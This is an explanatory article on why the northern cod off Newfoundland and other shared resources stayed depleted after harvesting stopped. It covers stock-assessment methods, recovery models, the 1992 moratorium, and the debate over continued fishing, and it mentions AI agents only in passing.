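# Fisheries and aquifers that stayed depleted after the harvesting stopped, and what they imply for AI agents that share a resource

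## What it means for a collapse to outlast its cause

Fish stocks, groundwater and pastures are shared resources. Many people use them, it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Some have stayed depleted for decades after the harvesting stopped, although most renew themselves and people usually expect them to recover. The best-known case is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, whose commercial fishery Canada closed in 1992 and reopened only in 2024.

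When a resource stays low after a closure, the practical question is whether it is recovering slowly and only needs time, or whether something is holding it down, in which case waiting may achieve nothing. Many fisheries could face this question. According to the seafood certification body MSC (2026), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now classes 62.4% of the fish stocks it assesses as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5% two years earlier, though a new method and a larger set of stocks may explain part of the drop. The question also matters for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that choose and carry out actions toward a goal over many steps, if people let them harvest such resources.

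### How scientists measure a fish stock

A stock is a population of one species in one area that managers assess and treat as a unit. Nobody can count the fish in a stock, so the figures for northern cod in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) come from a model that combines trawl surveys, inshore surveys and records of the catch by age. These figures all have wide margins of error.

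The main figure is the spawning stock biomass (SSB), the total weight of fish old enough to breed. For northern cod it was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026 (95% confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000). Recruitment is the number of young fish that join the stock in a year. The Canadian assessment counts them at age zero and estimates 1.23 billion for 2026. Other assessments count recruits only once they are large enough to catch, which makes recruitment hard to compare between stocks.

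Fishing mortality (F) is the yearly rate at which fishing kills fish, and natural mortality (M) is the rate for everything else, such as predators, hunger and disease. Both rates apply continuously to the fish still alive, so a combined rate of 0.2 kills about 18% of the fish in a year, not 20%. For cod aged five and over in 2025, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated F at 0.04 and M at 0.26. Together those rates kill about 26% of the fish in a year, with fishing causing a small part of the deaths. M is harder to estimate than F because fish that die uncaught don't appear in landing records. Estimates of M for northern cod since 1995 range from 0.22 to 0.88.

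Surplus production is the weight that a stock would gain in a year if nobody caught anything. Scientists calculate it by adding the year's catch to the change in biomass. Suppose a stock weighs 100,000 tonnes in January and the same a year later, after boats have landed 15,000 tonnes. Its surplus production is 15,000 tonnes, all of which the fishery took. If the weight stays level with no catch, surplus production is zero, and something other than that year's fishing must be preventing growth. Northern cod was close to this second condition from 2017 to 2024, when its surplus production hovered around zero. It was positive in 2025.

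Canadian managers compare a stock's spawning stock biomass (SSB) with a limit reference point (LRP), the level below which they judge the stock to be seriously harmed. A stock below the LRP is in the Critical Zone, and a stock above it is in the Cautious Zone or, at higher biomass, the Healthy Zone. The LRP for northern cod is 40% of B_MSY, the biomass at which a stock supports its largest sustainable catch, and the 2026 SSB is 2.3 times that limit. Managers treat cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence as a separate stock, which Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) put at 30% of its LRP in 2025 and which has been in the Critical Zone since 1990.

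### The logistic model and a 23-year wait

How long should a recovery take if nothing is wrong? The simplest answer comes from the logistic model of population growth with a term for fishing:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB

The equation dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB gives the rate at which the biomass of a stock, B, changes over time, t, in years. K is the carrying capacity, the average biomass that the stock would reach without fishing. F is fishing mortality, and r is the maximum growth rate, which the stock approaches when it is very small. The first term, rB(1 − B/K), is the surplus production. It is zero when B is 0 or K, and it peaks when B is half of K. Tsikliras and Froese (2019), in *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, give the yearly version that the fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer introduced in 1954, which uses the catch in tonnes in place of FB.

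Growth per tonne of fish is r(1 − B/K), which is highest when the stock is smallest. Biologists call this compensation. With fewer fish, each finds more food and more places to hide, and disease spreads less easily. Because of compensation, any stock above zero in this logistic model returns to K when F is zero.

It can take a very long time, however. With F at zero, the time that a stock needs to grow from B₀ to B is

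t = (1/r) × ln[ B(K − B₀) / (B₀(K − B)) ]

A slow recovery does not prove that something is holding a stock down. In the logistic model, a stock with r = 0.2 a year that is at 1% of K when fishing stops needs 5 × ln 99, or about 23 years, to reach half of K. Most of the visible gain comes late. After ten years the stock is still at only 7% of K, and anyone looking at a graph would probably conclude that the closure had failed. It passes 20% of K after 16 years. In this model that is also 40% of B_MSY, the rule behind the northern cod's LRP, so a stock growing normally could spend 16 years in the Critical Zone with no fishing.

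The value of 0.2 is close to the estimates for cod in cold water. *Maximum population growth rates and recovery times for Atlantic cod, Gadus morhua* (Myers, Mertz and Fowlow, 1997) calculated r for 20 cod populations from the number of new spawners that each spawner produces at low density, the age at maturity and the survival of adults. It put r at 0.17 for northern cod, which mature at about seven years in water near freezing, and at 0.62 for cod in the Celtic Sea, which mature at three. At those rates, a stock reduced to 1% of K would take about 27 years to recover to half of K off Newfoundland and a little over seven in the Celtic Sea. The life-history model in *Influence of growth and survival costs of reproduction on Atlantic cod* gave a lower range for cod on the northern Grand Bank, 0.135 to 0.164, at which the same recovery would take 28 to 34 years.

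Early expectations for northern cod were far more hopeful. Myers and colleagues recount an initial projection that the spawning biomass would return to near historic levels after a two-year moratorium. (A moratorium officially closes a commercial fishery but may still allow small-scale, scientific or accidental catch.) Another analysis treated the largest jump between two successive survey estimates as real growth and put r at about 1, which would shorten the 23 years to fewer than five. Myers and colleagues attributed nearly all of that jump to survey error. They expected the depleted Canadian cod stocks to double about every four years under average conditions, and to need at least a decade of minimal fishing.

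Even these figures may be too optimistic. One criticism of the simple curve that Tsikliras and Froese list is that it overestimates the recovery potential of depleted stocks. Myers and colleagues also assumed an M of 0.2, but Canadian estimates for northern cod since 1995 average 0.47. Fishing may have lowered r as well. *Life history consequences of overexploitation to population recovery in Northwest Atlantic cod* (2005) links decades of heavy fishing to cod maturing younger and smaller, probably through genetic change, and then dying sooner, which slows population growth.

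### Four reasons a resource may stay low

Slow growth is one of four explanations for a resource that is still depleted years after a closure, and the remedy depends on which is true.

*Harvesting continued.* A closed fishery may still be killing fish, because a moratorium can leave some catch in place. Even a small catch can delay or prevent recovery. In the example above, an F of 0.05 lengthens the recovery from 23 years to 33. At 0.1 the stock slowly approaches half of K but never reaches it, and at 0.2 it does not grow at all. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding* (Hilborn, Hively and colleagues, 2014) describes a dispute on this point. An influential analysis from 2000 had found that many collapsed stocks failed to recover. The fisheries scientist Pamela Mace objected that it had not checked whether fishing had fallen enough to expect a recovery,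 and that its data ended too early to show one.

*The small population suppresses its own growth.* In depensation, also called an Allee effect, growth per fish falls as the stock shrinks, which is the reverse of compensation. Fish may fail to find mates, or predators may keep eating the same number of fish from a smaller stock. If the effect is strong enough, the stock shrinks even without fishing.

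*The environment changed.* A productivity regime is a period of years in which the environment holds a stock's growth at a different average level. In the model, r or K has changed. Such a shift is easy to mistake for the effect of having too few spawners, because when conditions worsen, fewer young fish survive and the spawning stock shrinks some years later as a result. Hilborn and colleagues cite an analysis in which environmental regimes best explained changes in recruitment for 50% of stocks, while stock size was the best explanation for only 15%.

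*Growth is slow.* In this case, the closure is working and nothing else is preventing recovery. Hilborn and colleagues also report a study in which overfished stocks generally recovered in less than 20 years once fishing fell to the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. Very depleted stocks and slow-growing species needed longer.

The explanations lead to different forecasts for the years after harvesting truly stops.

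| Why the resource is still low | What happens once harvesting truly stops | What would end the depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting continued | Growth picks up at once, close to r if the stock is small | Ending the remaining catch |
| The small population suppresses its own growth | Below some level the stock shrinks or stays put; above it, growth per fish rises as the stock grows | Lifting the stock past that level, for instance by restocking |
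| The environment changed | Growth stays poor whatever the size of the stock, then improves when conditions do | A change in conditions |
| The growth is merely slow | A similar percentage gain each year from the start, on average, until the stock is large | Time |

In practice the causes overlap. A catch that does little harm when the growth rate r is 0.2 can stop a recovery if a bad environment cuts r to 0.05. People could then argue for years over whether fishing or the environment was to blame, and both sides would be partly right. The yearly figures are also noisy. Hilborn and colleagues found 84 stock-years in which both the biomass and the fishing rate were below a fifth of the levels that give the largest sustainable catch, and the stock grew in 82% of them. A single year without growth in a depleted, lightly fished stock therefore means little, though ten such years would be hard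 to explain by slow growth.

### Thresholds, hysteresis and degrees of irreversibility

Lock-in is any process, other than slow growth alone, that keeps a resource depleted after the harvesting that depleted it has ended. The clearest form involves a threshold, a level below which the resource keeps falling or stays low after harvesting stops. For example, a fish stock with a threshold at 5% of K recovers if fishing ends when the stock is at 6%, but not if fishing ends at 4%. This dependence on the past, in which removing the cause of a change does not reverse it, is called hysteresis.

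Ecologists describe such a system as having alternative stable states. According to Beisner (2003), it returns to its old state after a small disturbance but may settle into another after a large one. The experimental test is whether the new state persists once the manipulation ends. A fishing moratorium is a rough version of that test, and a poor one if boats keep fishing or the climate shifts. A collapse can also persist for a simpler reason, which is that conditions are still bad. Walker and Meyers (2004), who built a database of ecological thresholds, separate systems with more than one stable state from systems that can pass through different regimes but have only one. A stock in a bad productivity regime may well be of the second kind, and is then likely to rise when conditions improve. The diagnosis matters because alternative stable states imply a radically different view of management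 options, as Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) argue in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*.

"Irreversible" is an imprecise word. A depletion is *slow* to reverse if the resource recovers by itself after harvesting stops. It is *reversible with intervention* if recovery also requires action such as restocking a bay or controlling a predator. It is *irreversible* if no available action would restore the resource within the period that people care about. That period varies, since a 34-year recovery is brief for a species but takes up most of a fisher's working life. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* makes the same point about scales of time and space, and reports that 74.7% of the articles it analysed that use these terms in substance never define them.

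Official categories also blur the distinction. *Operationalizing Thresholds to Serious Harm* (Marentette, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm on which the Canadian LRP is based as a state that "may be irreversible or only slowly reversible", whether the cause is fishing, some other human impact or nature. Thirty years in the Critical Zone is compatible with all four explanations. "Collapse" also has competing definitions. Hilborn and colleagues quote one that means a biomass below a fifth of B_MSY and another that requires a failure to recover after fishing has fallen. Under the second, every collapse outlasts its cause by definition.

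Fish can breed, but pumping can permanently compress the clay layers in an aquifer (the rock and sediment that hold groundwater) and destroy space that once held water. Economic factors can prolong any of these conditions, even a stock's slow growth. Subsidies, for example, lower the cost of fishing, and Tsikliras and Froese point out that this lets fleets keep working a depleted stock after the catch no longer pays for the effort.

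## What happened to the northern cod, from the 1960s to 2026

Northern cod live on the continental shelf between Labrador and the Grand Bank, where boats traditionally caught 150,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, European factory trawlers pushed the catch far above that, to a peak of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Canadian boats landed only about 120,000 tonnes that year. Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union together landed about 400,000, according to *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), by Baird, Bishop and Murphy. All three were government scientists, and Baird and Bishop had written the 1987 stock assessment, whose estimate later proved far too high.

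The stock could not support such catches. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) concludes that it can probably sustain a yearly harvest of about 10% of its biomass, and cites simulations that put the historic biomass at 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes. Even at the upper figure, the 1968 catch was 23% of the stock. International managers at first did little except regulate the mesh size of the nets, on the theory that a stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. They introduced catch quotas in the early 1970s but set them higher than the fleets could fill. Fishing mortality (F) on the most heavily fished ages came close to 1.0, a rate that by itself kills about 63% of the fish in a year. By 1978 the catch had fallen to 138,500 tonnes, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website.

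In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limit to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign share of the catch. Managers wanted to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes, and planned catches at a fishing rate (F) of 0.16 until 1983, when they believed they had succeeded. They then moved to a standard target called F0.1, the rate at which a small increase in fishing adds a tenth as much to the yield from each young fish as the same increase would in an unfished stock. For northern cod, F0.1 was 0.20.

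According to the 1990 assessment, the biomass of the northern cod stock increased about 2.5 times between the mid-1970s and 1984. From 1982, boats landed between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year.

### The assessments of the 1980s

Canada set those quotas using estimates of the stock that were much too high. The assessors worked backwards from the ages of the fish that boats landed. If the fleet catches a thousand ten-year-olds this year, at least a thousand nine-year-olds must have been alive last year, plus those that died of other causes. The method reconstructs the past fairly well but is weak on the present, because nobody has yet caught most of the fish now in the sea. To estimate the current number, the assessors needed an outside index. They had two, the catch per hour of commercial trawlers and an autumn survey by research vessels. The survey always indicated a smaller stock. The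 assessors usually picked a figure midway between the two, though Baird and colleagues conceded that they had no justification for weighting the indices that way.

Offshore trawlers could search for cod, while inshore crews mostly set traps, gillnets and lines near the coast in summer and depended on the cod coming to them. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the fisheries department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that in 1985 and 1986 the offshore fishery was booming while the inshore fishery had "some of the worst summers in a generation". Inshore fishers blamed the trawlers, while several government scientists blamed cold water.

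People inside and outside the government worked out what was wrong. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) describes a paper that George Winters, who headed a division of the department in Newfoundland, wrote for a meeting in November 1986. Winters argued that the assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He also found that inshore catches tended to be lower when trawlers took a larger fraction of the stock. Researchers at Memorial University reached a similar conclusion in a review paid for by an association of inshore fishers, but the department dismissed the review as superficial.

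The government's advisory committee partly agreed with the critics. It accepted that its past estimates had been too high, and that catches in line with the F0.1 target would have been 30% to 70% lower than it had advised. It then repeated the earlier estimate of how much the stock had grown.

A single research survey seems to have persuaded the assessors that the stock was larger than it was. In autumn 1986 the survey vessels caught far more cod than in any earlier year, which brought the survey into line with the trawler catch rates. The stock could not have grown that much in a year, but the assessors had reason to think that most of the increase came from fish the 1984 and 1985 surveys may have missed. Bottom water in those two years had been the coldest since the surveys began, and survey catches of some lightly fished flatfish had dropped too. The 1987 assessment therefore put the biomass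 of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes, and the quota for 1988 was 266,000 tonnes. A later assessment cut the 1986 biomass estimate to about 60% of the earlier one.

By early 1989 the assessors had found the error and calculated that the F0.1 target now allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the assessors expected to keep the biomass level for a year. The quota for 1991 also exceeded the target. Hutchings and colleagues report that the scientific committee calculated an F0.1 catch of 100,000 tonnes but advised that there was no need to reduce the catch to that level that year. The minister's advisory body of officials and industry representatives then considered only options from 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes, and the minister chose 190,000.

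### Why offshore catch rates stayed high

Cod gather in dense schools before and during spawning, and the offshore fleet did most of its fishing on those schools in winter. A skipper's catch per hour therefore depended on how dense the remaining schools were, and much less on how many there were. Fisheries scientists call the result hyperstability, meaning that the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock. A common way to write it is

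U = qN^β

Here U is the catch per hour, N is the number of fish, and q measures how efficiently the boats catch them. If β is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If β is below 1, the catch rate is hyperstable. With β at 0.3, for example, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still gives half the old catch rate.

In the last years of the fishery, most of the shelf was emptying of cod while a few patches stayed rich. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the research tows by how much cod they brought up. Between 1981 and 1992, tows with under 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% of the total, and tows with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. About 1.5% of tows brought up more than 500 kg throughout that period, and that share fell to zero only after 1992. A fleet that could find the rich patches would have noticed little of the decline.

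Rose and colleagues followed one such patch, in a migration route off eastern Newfoundland called the Bonavista corridor. Trawler catch rates there jumped in 1990, peaked in the winter of 1991 and were still high when the offshore fishery closed in February 1992. Sound-based surveys each June gave a very different picture:

| June of | Estimated cod in the Bonavista corridor (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 450,000 |
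| 1991 | 300,000 |
| 1992 | 100,000 |
| 1993 | 20,000 |
| 1994 | 2,000 |

Rose and colleagues concluded that cod from the north had moved into this area. Hutchings had argued that the cod had not moved and that boats fished out the northern grounds first. Either way, the catch rate in the south was a bad guide to the whole stock. Even inshore catches became misleading. In 1990, traps in the southern part of the range took their largest catch since at least 1975, while catches off Labrador were collapsing.

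Hyperstability probably explains less of the 1980s error than people often suggest when they treat it as the main lesson of northern cod. The trawler index more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The stock was growing in those years, but the index grew faster, and Baird and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the fleet becoming more efficient. In the equation, that is a rise in q, which would mislead assessors even if β were 1. A research survey also contributed heavily to the 1987 mistake, and its results don't depend on where skippers choose to fish.

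In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) tested this directly by re-estimating the past stock from research data alone. Catch rates had inflated the official estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. From 1989, the government had a far lower estimate but still allowed nearly twice the catch that its target implied.

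### The closure of July 1992

The estimate of harvestable biomass dropped by 500,000 tonnes between 1991 and 1992, which was the immediate reason for the closure, according to Myers and Cadigan (1994) in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*. They estimated that the spawning biomass fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 tonnes in 1992.

It is less clear how sudden the fall was. Bishop, Murphy and colleagues (1993), in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, dated some of the first signs to the autumn survey of 1990, while Myers and Cadigan found a gradual decline that began in 1985. The difference came largely from how they treated survey errors. The usual analysis assumed that errors in the counts of three-year-olds and four-year-olds were unrelated. In practice, a survey that overcounts one age tends to overcount the others, because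 the net or the weather affects them all. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for this, the apparent peak just before the crash disappeared.

On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a moratorium on the commercial fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Protesters tried to break into the room where Crosbie was speaking (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Cod Moratorium of 1992*). The closure was to last until the spring of 1994, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's press release, *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992).

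The two-year figure apparently came from a graph in a government press release, which projected that the spawning biomass would grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. Hutchings and colleagues reconstructed the calculation. The department seems to have taken its latest estimates of the number of fish at each age, treated them as exact, and assumed no fishing and a natural mortality (M) of 0.2. The graph's "high" and "low" lines came from two different estimation methods, although they looked like a margin of error.

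For the projection to hold, the stock had to grow by 126% to 200% a year. Myers and colleagues estimated an r of 0.17, at which the stock would grow by about 19% a year and take more than ten years to increase sixfold. Hutchings and colleagues noted that only three of the 20 cod stocks in that study could be expected to grow as fast as the department's figures required. The projection's starting point was probably too high as well. A sixfold rise to 600,000 tonnes implies a starting stock of about 100,000 tonnes, several times the 22,000 tonnes that Myers and Cadigan estimated two years later.

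### From the low of 1995 to the quota of 2026

The spawning stock biomass (SSB) kept falling after the closure and reached its lowest point in 1995. By then the government had extended the moratorium, which it did not officially end until 26 June 2024, according to Field's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*. Limited inshore fishing continued in most of the years between.

The biomass stayed low through the rest of the 1990s and then rose, mostly between 2010 and 2016. Fisheries and Oceans Canada describes the stock as stable from 2016 to 2024. Paul Regular, who leads the department's assessment of the stock, said in March 2024 that growth seemed to have stalled. By then the department had moved the stock out of the Critical Zone, under a new assessment method and a lower limit reference point (LRP). The commercial fishery reopened that summer with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which rose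 to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

| Year | SSB at the start of the year, tonnes (95% interval) | SSB as a multiple of the current LRP | Commercial quota, tonnes | Reported catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 284,000 (198,000–410,000) | 1.2 | Moratorium | 12,475 |
| 2023 | 291,000 (217,000–389,000) | 1.2 | Moratorium | 13,083 |
| 2024 | 338,000 (268,000–426,000) | 1.4 | 18,000 | 15,705 |
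| 2025 | 449,000 (363,000–554,000) | 1.9 | 38,000 | 28,245 |
| 2026 | 542,000 (423,000–696,000) | 2.3 | 59,000 | Not yet available |

The quotas run from July to June and the catch figures cover calendar years, so the last two columns do not match exactly. The catch figures also exclude recreational fishing, which the department estimated at about 1,900 tonnes a year from 2006 to 2019.

All the biomass figures in the table come from the 2026 assessment and differ from those officials published at the time. The 2025 assessment put the stock at 524,000 tonnes in January 2025. The 2026 assessment put it at 449,000 for the same month, after scientists dropped the tagging records since 2020. For reasons still unknown, fishers had returned fewer tags than expected as catches rose, which made fishing mortality look lower than the surveys and reported catches implied. Comparing the old figure for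 2025 with the new one for 2026 would show growth of 3%, whereas the current assessment shows 21%.

The northern cod's spawning biomass has nearly doubled since 2022, and Canada's fisheries department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone. *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the spawning biomass as the largest of any cod stock in the world. The standard account for three decades, that the cod never recovered, now needs qualification. On the thirtieth anniversary of the closure, the Newfoundland broadcaster VOCM still reported that the stocks were "deep in the critical zone".

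The cod stock is still much smaller than it used to be. The 2026 estimate is about a third of the 1.6 million tonnes that Myers and Cadigan gave for 1962, although the two figures come from different models. It is also below the department's high projection of 600,000 tonnes for 1994. The new quota is 22% of the 1988 quota.

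## The view that fishing never fully stopped

The simplest explanation for why northern cod stayed at low numbers for three decades is that people kept catching them. This explanation doesn't depend on a threshold or a change in the ocean. The fisheries scientist Jeffrey Hutchings wrote in a comment for Sustainable Fisheries UW that fishing "did not cease with the 1992 moratorium" and that the catch probably impaired recovery in some years.

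### What people caught during the moratorium

After the closure, people could still catch cod for food with hook and line, and they took most of the roughly 9,000 tonnes reported caught in 1993. The government then ended the unrestricted food fishery and allowed at most a few days of food fishing a year for the rest of the decade. Foreign boats outside the 200-mile limit had caught about 10,000 tonnes in the first half of 1992, but by 2000 their accidental catch was down to 50 to 80 tonnes a year. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL in February 2003* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 2003) gives these figures in its year-by-year account of the catch.

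In 1995 a research vessel found a dense group of cod in Smith Sound, an arm of Trinity Bay on Newfoundland's east coast. Fishers paid to monitor the stock also had good catches along part of the coast. The minister allowed a catch of 4,000 tonnes in 1998, mostly for an inshore "index" fishery meant to collect data, and 9,000 tonnes in 1999.

The 1999 quota had little evidence behind it. In Lilly and colleagues' reconstruction, the minister's advisory council assumed that the actual 1998 catch was about 6,000 tonnes, rather than the reported 4,500. Tagging suggested that this catch had killed only about 5% of the fish. Catch rates in the monitoring gillnets were growing about 1.5-fold a year, so the council seems to have multiplied 6,000 by 1.5. It admitted that nobody could set a quota for this stock "in a defensible scientific manner". The fishery's own catch rates then fell steadily until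 2002, and the government closed the fishery in 2003.

The table lists reported catches alongside estimates from *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025). Spawning stock biomass (SSB) is the sum of the paper's figures for mature fish of each age.

| Year | Reported catch, tonnes | SSB at the start of the year, tonnes | F on seven-year-olds | M on seven-year-olds |
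|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 300 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 1996 | 1,700 | 15,000 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 1997 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 1998 | 4,500 | 28,000 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1999 | 8,500 | 35,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2000 | 5,400 | 34,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 2001 | 6,900 | 31,000 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 2002 | 4,200 | 25,000 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The best evidence for this view is that the spawning stock nearly tripled in the three years of very small catches, then stopped growing and shrank once the fishery reopened. Hutchings estimated fishing mortality (F) in those five years at 0.15 to 0.35, and Regular and colleagues' estimates for fish aged six to eight are almost the same. Myers and colleagues had estimated the stock's maximum growth rate (r) at 0.17, so fishing at such rates could plausibly have cancelled all of its growth. The comparison is rough, because r describes the whole stock and the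 fishery took far fewer of the younger fish.

The 2003 closure was not complete either. The government let boats fishing for winter flounder keep some cod, and they caught far more cod than flounder. Shelton (2006), in *Management strategies for recovery of northern cod*, called this effectively a commercial cod fishery. In 2006 the inshore commercial fishery reopened as a "stewardship" fishery, and recreational fishing reopened too. Hutchings noted that the government raised each licence holder's allowance by a third in 2013, a year after the spawning stock was at 12% of its limit reference point (LRP).

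### Why a small catch matters most when the stock is small

In the logistic model, a stock with r = 0.2 that starts at 1% of its carrying capacity (K) takes about 21 years to reach 40% of K if nobody fishes. That level is 80% of B_MSY, where the Healthy Zone begins for northern cod. With constant fishing at F = 0.1, the same recovery takes about 53 years.

A stock fished at a constant rate F still follows a logistic curve, but its growth rate falls from r to r − F and its ceiling falls from K to K(1 − F/r). In this case, fishing halves both. The slower growth alone would double the wait to 42 years. The lower ceiling adds another 11 years, because growth toward a ceiling of 50% of K slows well before the stock reaches 40%.

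However, managers usually set catches in tonnes, and a fixed tonnage harms a small stock far more than a large one. Suppose K is 2.5 million tonnes, the low end of the historic range that Rose and colleagues cite for northern cod, and boats take 5,000 tonnes a year.

| Size of the stock, tonnes | Growth in a year without fishing, tonnes | Share of that growth that 5,000 tonnes takes |
|---|---|---|
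| 25,000 | 4,950 | All of it |
| 250,000 | 45,000 | 11% |
| 1,250,000 | 125,000 | 4% |

A catch that has almost no effect on a large stock stops a small one from growing. Even a single year's catch of 5,000 tonnes sets the 25,000-tonne stock back by more than a year, while the 250,000-tonne stock regrows that amount in about six weeks.

Shelton's projections for the inshore cod in 2006 were about as sensitive. With a yearly catch of 1,000 tonnes, the risk that the spawning stock would grow by less than 5% a year was under 5%, but with 3,000 tonnes it was at least 50%. That 2,000-tonne difference must have seemed very small compared with the catches of the 1960s.

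### Fishing on top of poor growth

Even scientists who blamed fishing for the delay did not think it was the only cause. Shelton and colleagues (2006), in *Fishing under low productivity conditions is further delaying recovery of Northwest Atlantic cod*, named excessive fishing as the predominant cause of the stocks' depletion. But as the title indicates, they attributed the failure to recover at the predicted rates to low productivity as well as fishing. Shelton drew on this review when proposing a recovery target for northern cod of 5% a year. At that rate a stock takes 14 years to double, whereas Myers and colleagues had expected the Canadian stocks to double about every four years.

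Shelton also simulated northern cod over the long term, with and without fishing, as an inshore and an offshore group:

| Natural mortality (M) | Inshore fishing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 inshore, 0.6 offshore | None | The inshore group stops growing after a few years; the offshore group eventually declines |
| 0.2 inshore, 0.3 offshore | None | Both groups keep growing |
| 0.2 inshore, 0.3 offshore | F = 0.2 | Inshore spawning biomass in 2020 is about half what it would be without fishing |

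In these simulations, natural mortality determined whether the stock recovered, and fishing determined how quickly. The higher mortality rates were closer to surveys from the time, which implied a total mortality of about 0.9. Shelton used a lower natural mortality of 0.6 for the offshore group, partly because some of those deaths might have been unreported catch.

### The stall from 2016 to 2024

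If fishing were the whole explanation, the stock should have kept growing once fishing became light, and for a while it did. Average F on cod aged five and over has been below 0.05 since 2004. Regular and colleagues estimate that the SSB grew from 26,000 tonnes in 2005 to 451,000 in 2017, or about 27% a year, while the small inshore fisheries continued.

The cod then made no lasting gain from 2016 to 2024, although fishing mortality (F) stayed just as low. In the logistic model with an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.2, a stock that starts at a quarter of its carrying capacity and is fished at F = 0.05 would reach 47% of carrying capacity in eight years.

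Some scientists still blamed fishing. George Rose and Carl Walters ran the government's data through a different model in 2019. According to The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*, they concluded that the fisheries department had underestimated the role of overfishing in the collapse and overestimated natural causes, both then and in the recent recovery. They warned that "fishing more now means a longer rebuilding timeframe". The department nonetheless raised the quota by 30% that year, to 12,350 tonnes. The campaign group Oceana Canada, in *Northern Cod Failure Continues* (2020), objected that this figure left out the recreational catch.

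By then, fishing had only a small effect on the stock's growth, though Rose and Walters were surely right that a larger catch slows it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2019/050* (2019) put the chance that the stock would be larger in 2022 than in 2019 at between 63% and 73%, for catches ranging from zero to 1.3 times the 2018 level. Five years later, Regular and colleagues put the chance of growth by 2027 at 38% with no catch and 29% with 27,000 tonnes a year. The stock then grew by 60% in the two years to January 2026, while reported catches more than doubled. Because the stall ended as fishing increased, it is hard to blame fishing for it.

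The offshore cod are also a problem for this view in the earlier period. The reopened fishery of 1998 to 2002 worked almost entirely inshore, yet Lilly and colleagues found offshore biomass at less than 2% of its 1980s level, with few fish living past age five. The known offshore catch was tiny. Large shrimp trawlers in the northern part of the range discarded 5 tonnes of cod in 1995 and 13 tonnes in 1996. Smaller shrimp boats with few observers aboard joined them from 1997, so later discards may have been higher. With so few cod left offshore, even modest unrecorded losses could have mattered.

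### How much catch could be missing from the records

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the estimates of F depend on knowing the catch. Scientists mostly infer deaths from drops in survey counts, such as fewer seven-year-old cod this year than six-year-olds last year. They then use an assessment model to divide those deaths between fishing and natural causes, based on the reported catch and the tags that fishers send back. If a crew lands cod without reporting them and throws away the tags, the model is likely to count those deaths as natural mortality.

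Some catch is certainly missing from the reported landings. Nobody has to report recreational landings, so Regular and colleagues estimate them from returned tags. If recreational fishers return a fifth as many tags as commercial fishers, after a correction for tags that people keep, their catch is probably about a fifth as large. The estimated recreational catch varied widely from year to year and averaged about 30% of reported landings between 1997 and 2018. Discards add to the missing catch, and even a small weight of discards can contain a large number of young fish.

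The model allows for much of this, because it lets the true catch range from 1.1 to 2 times the reported figure for 1992 to 2005, and from 1.1 to about 1.6 times for 2006 to 2023. The true catch would have to fall well outside those ranges to change the conclusion.

F has typically been about 0.03 in recent years, and natural mortality (M) has averaged 0.47 since 1995. If M was really 0.2, the value scientists traditionally assumed for cod, and hidden fishing caused the rest of the deaths, F would have been 0.30, ten times the estimate. Reported catches from 2016 to 2023 were between 9,500 and 13,100 tonnes, so the true catch would have been at least 95,000 tonnes a year. The whole inshore fleet landed 117,000 tonnes in 1990, its best year of that era. A fishery of that size is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the same harbours.

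Estimates of M are unstable. Regular and colleagues put it at 0.59 for 2023, and two years later Fisheries and Oceans Canada put it at 0.31 for the same year. Even with the lower figure, the true catch would have to be four to five times the estimated catch to bring M down to 0.2.

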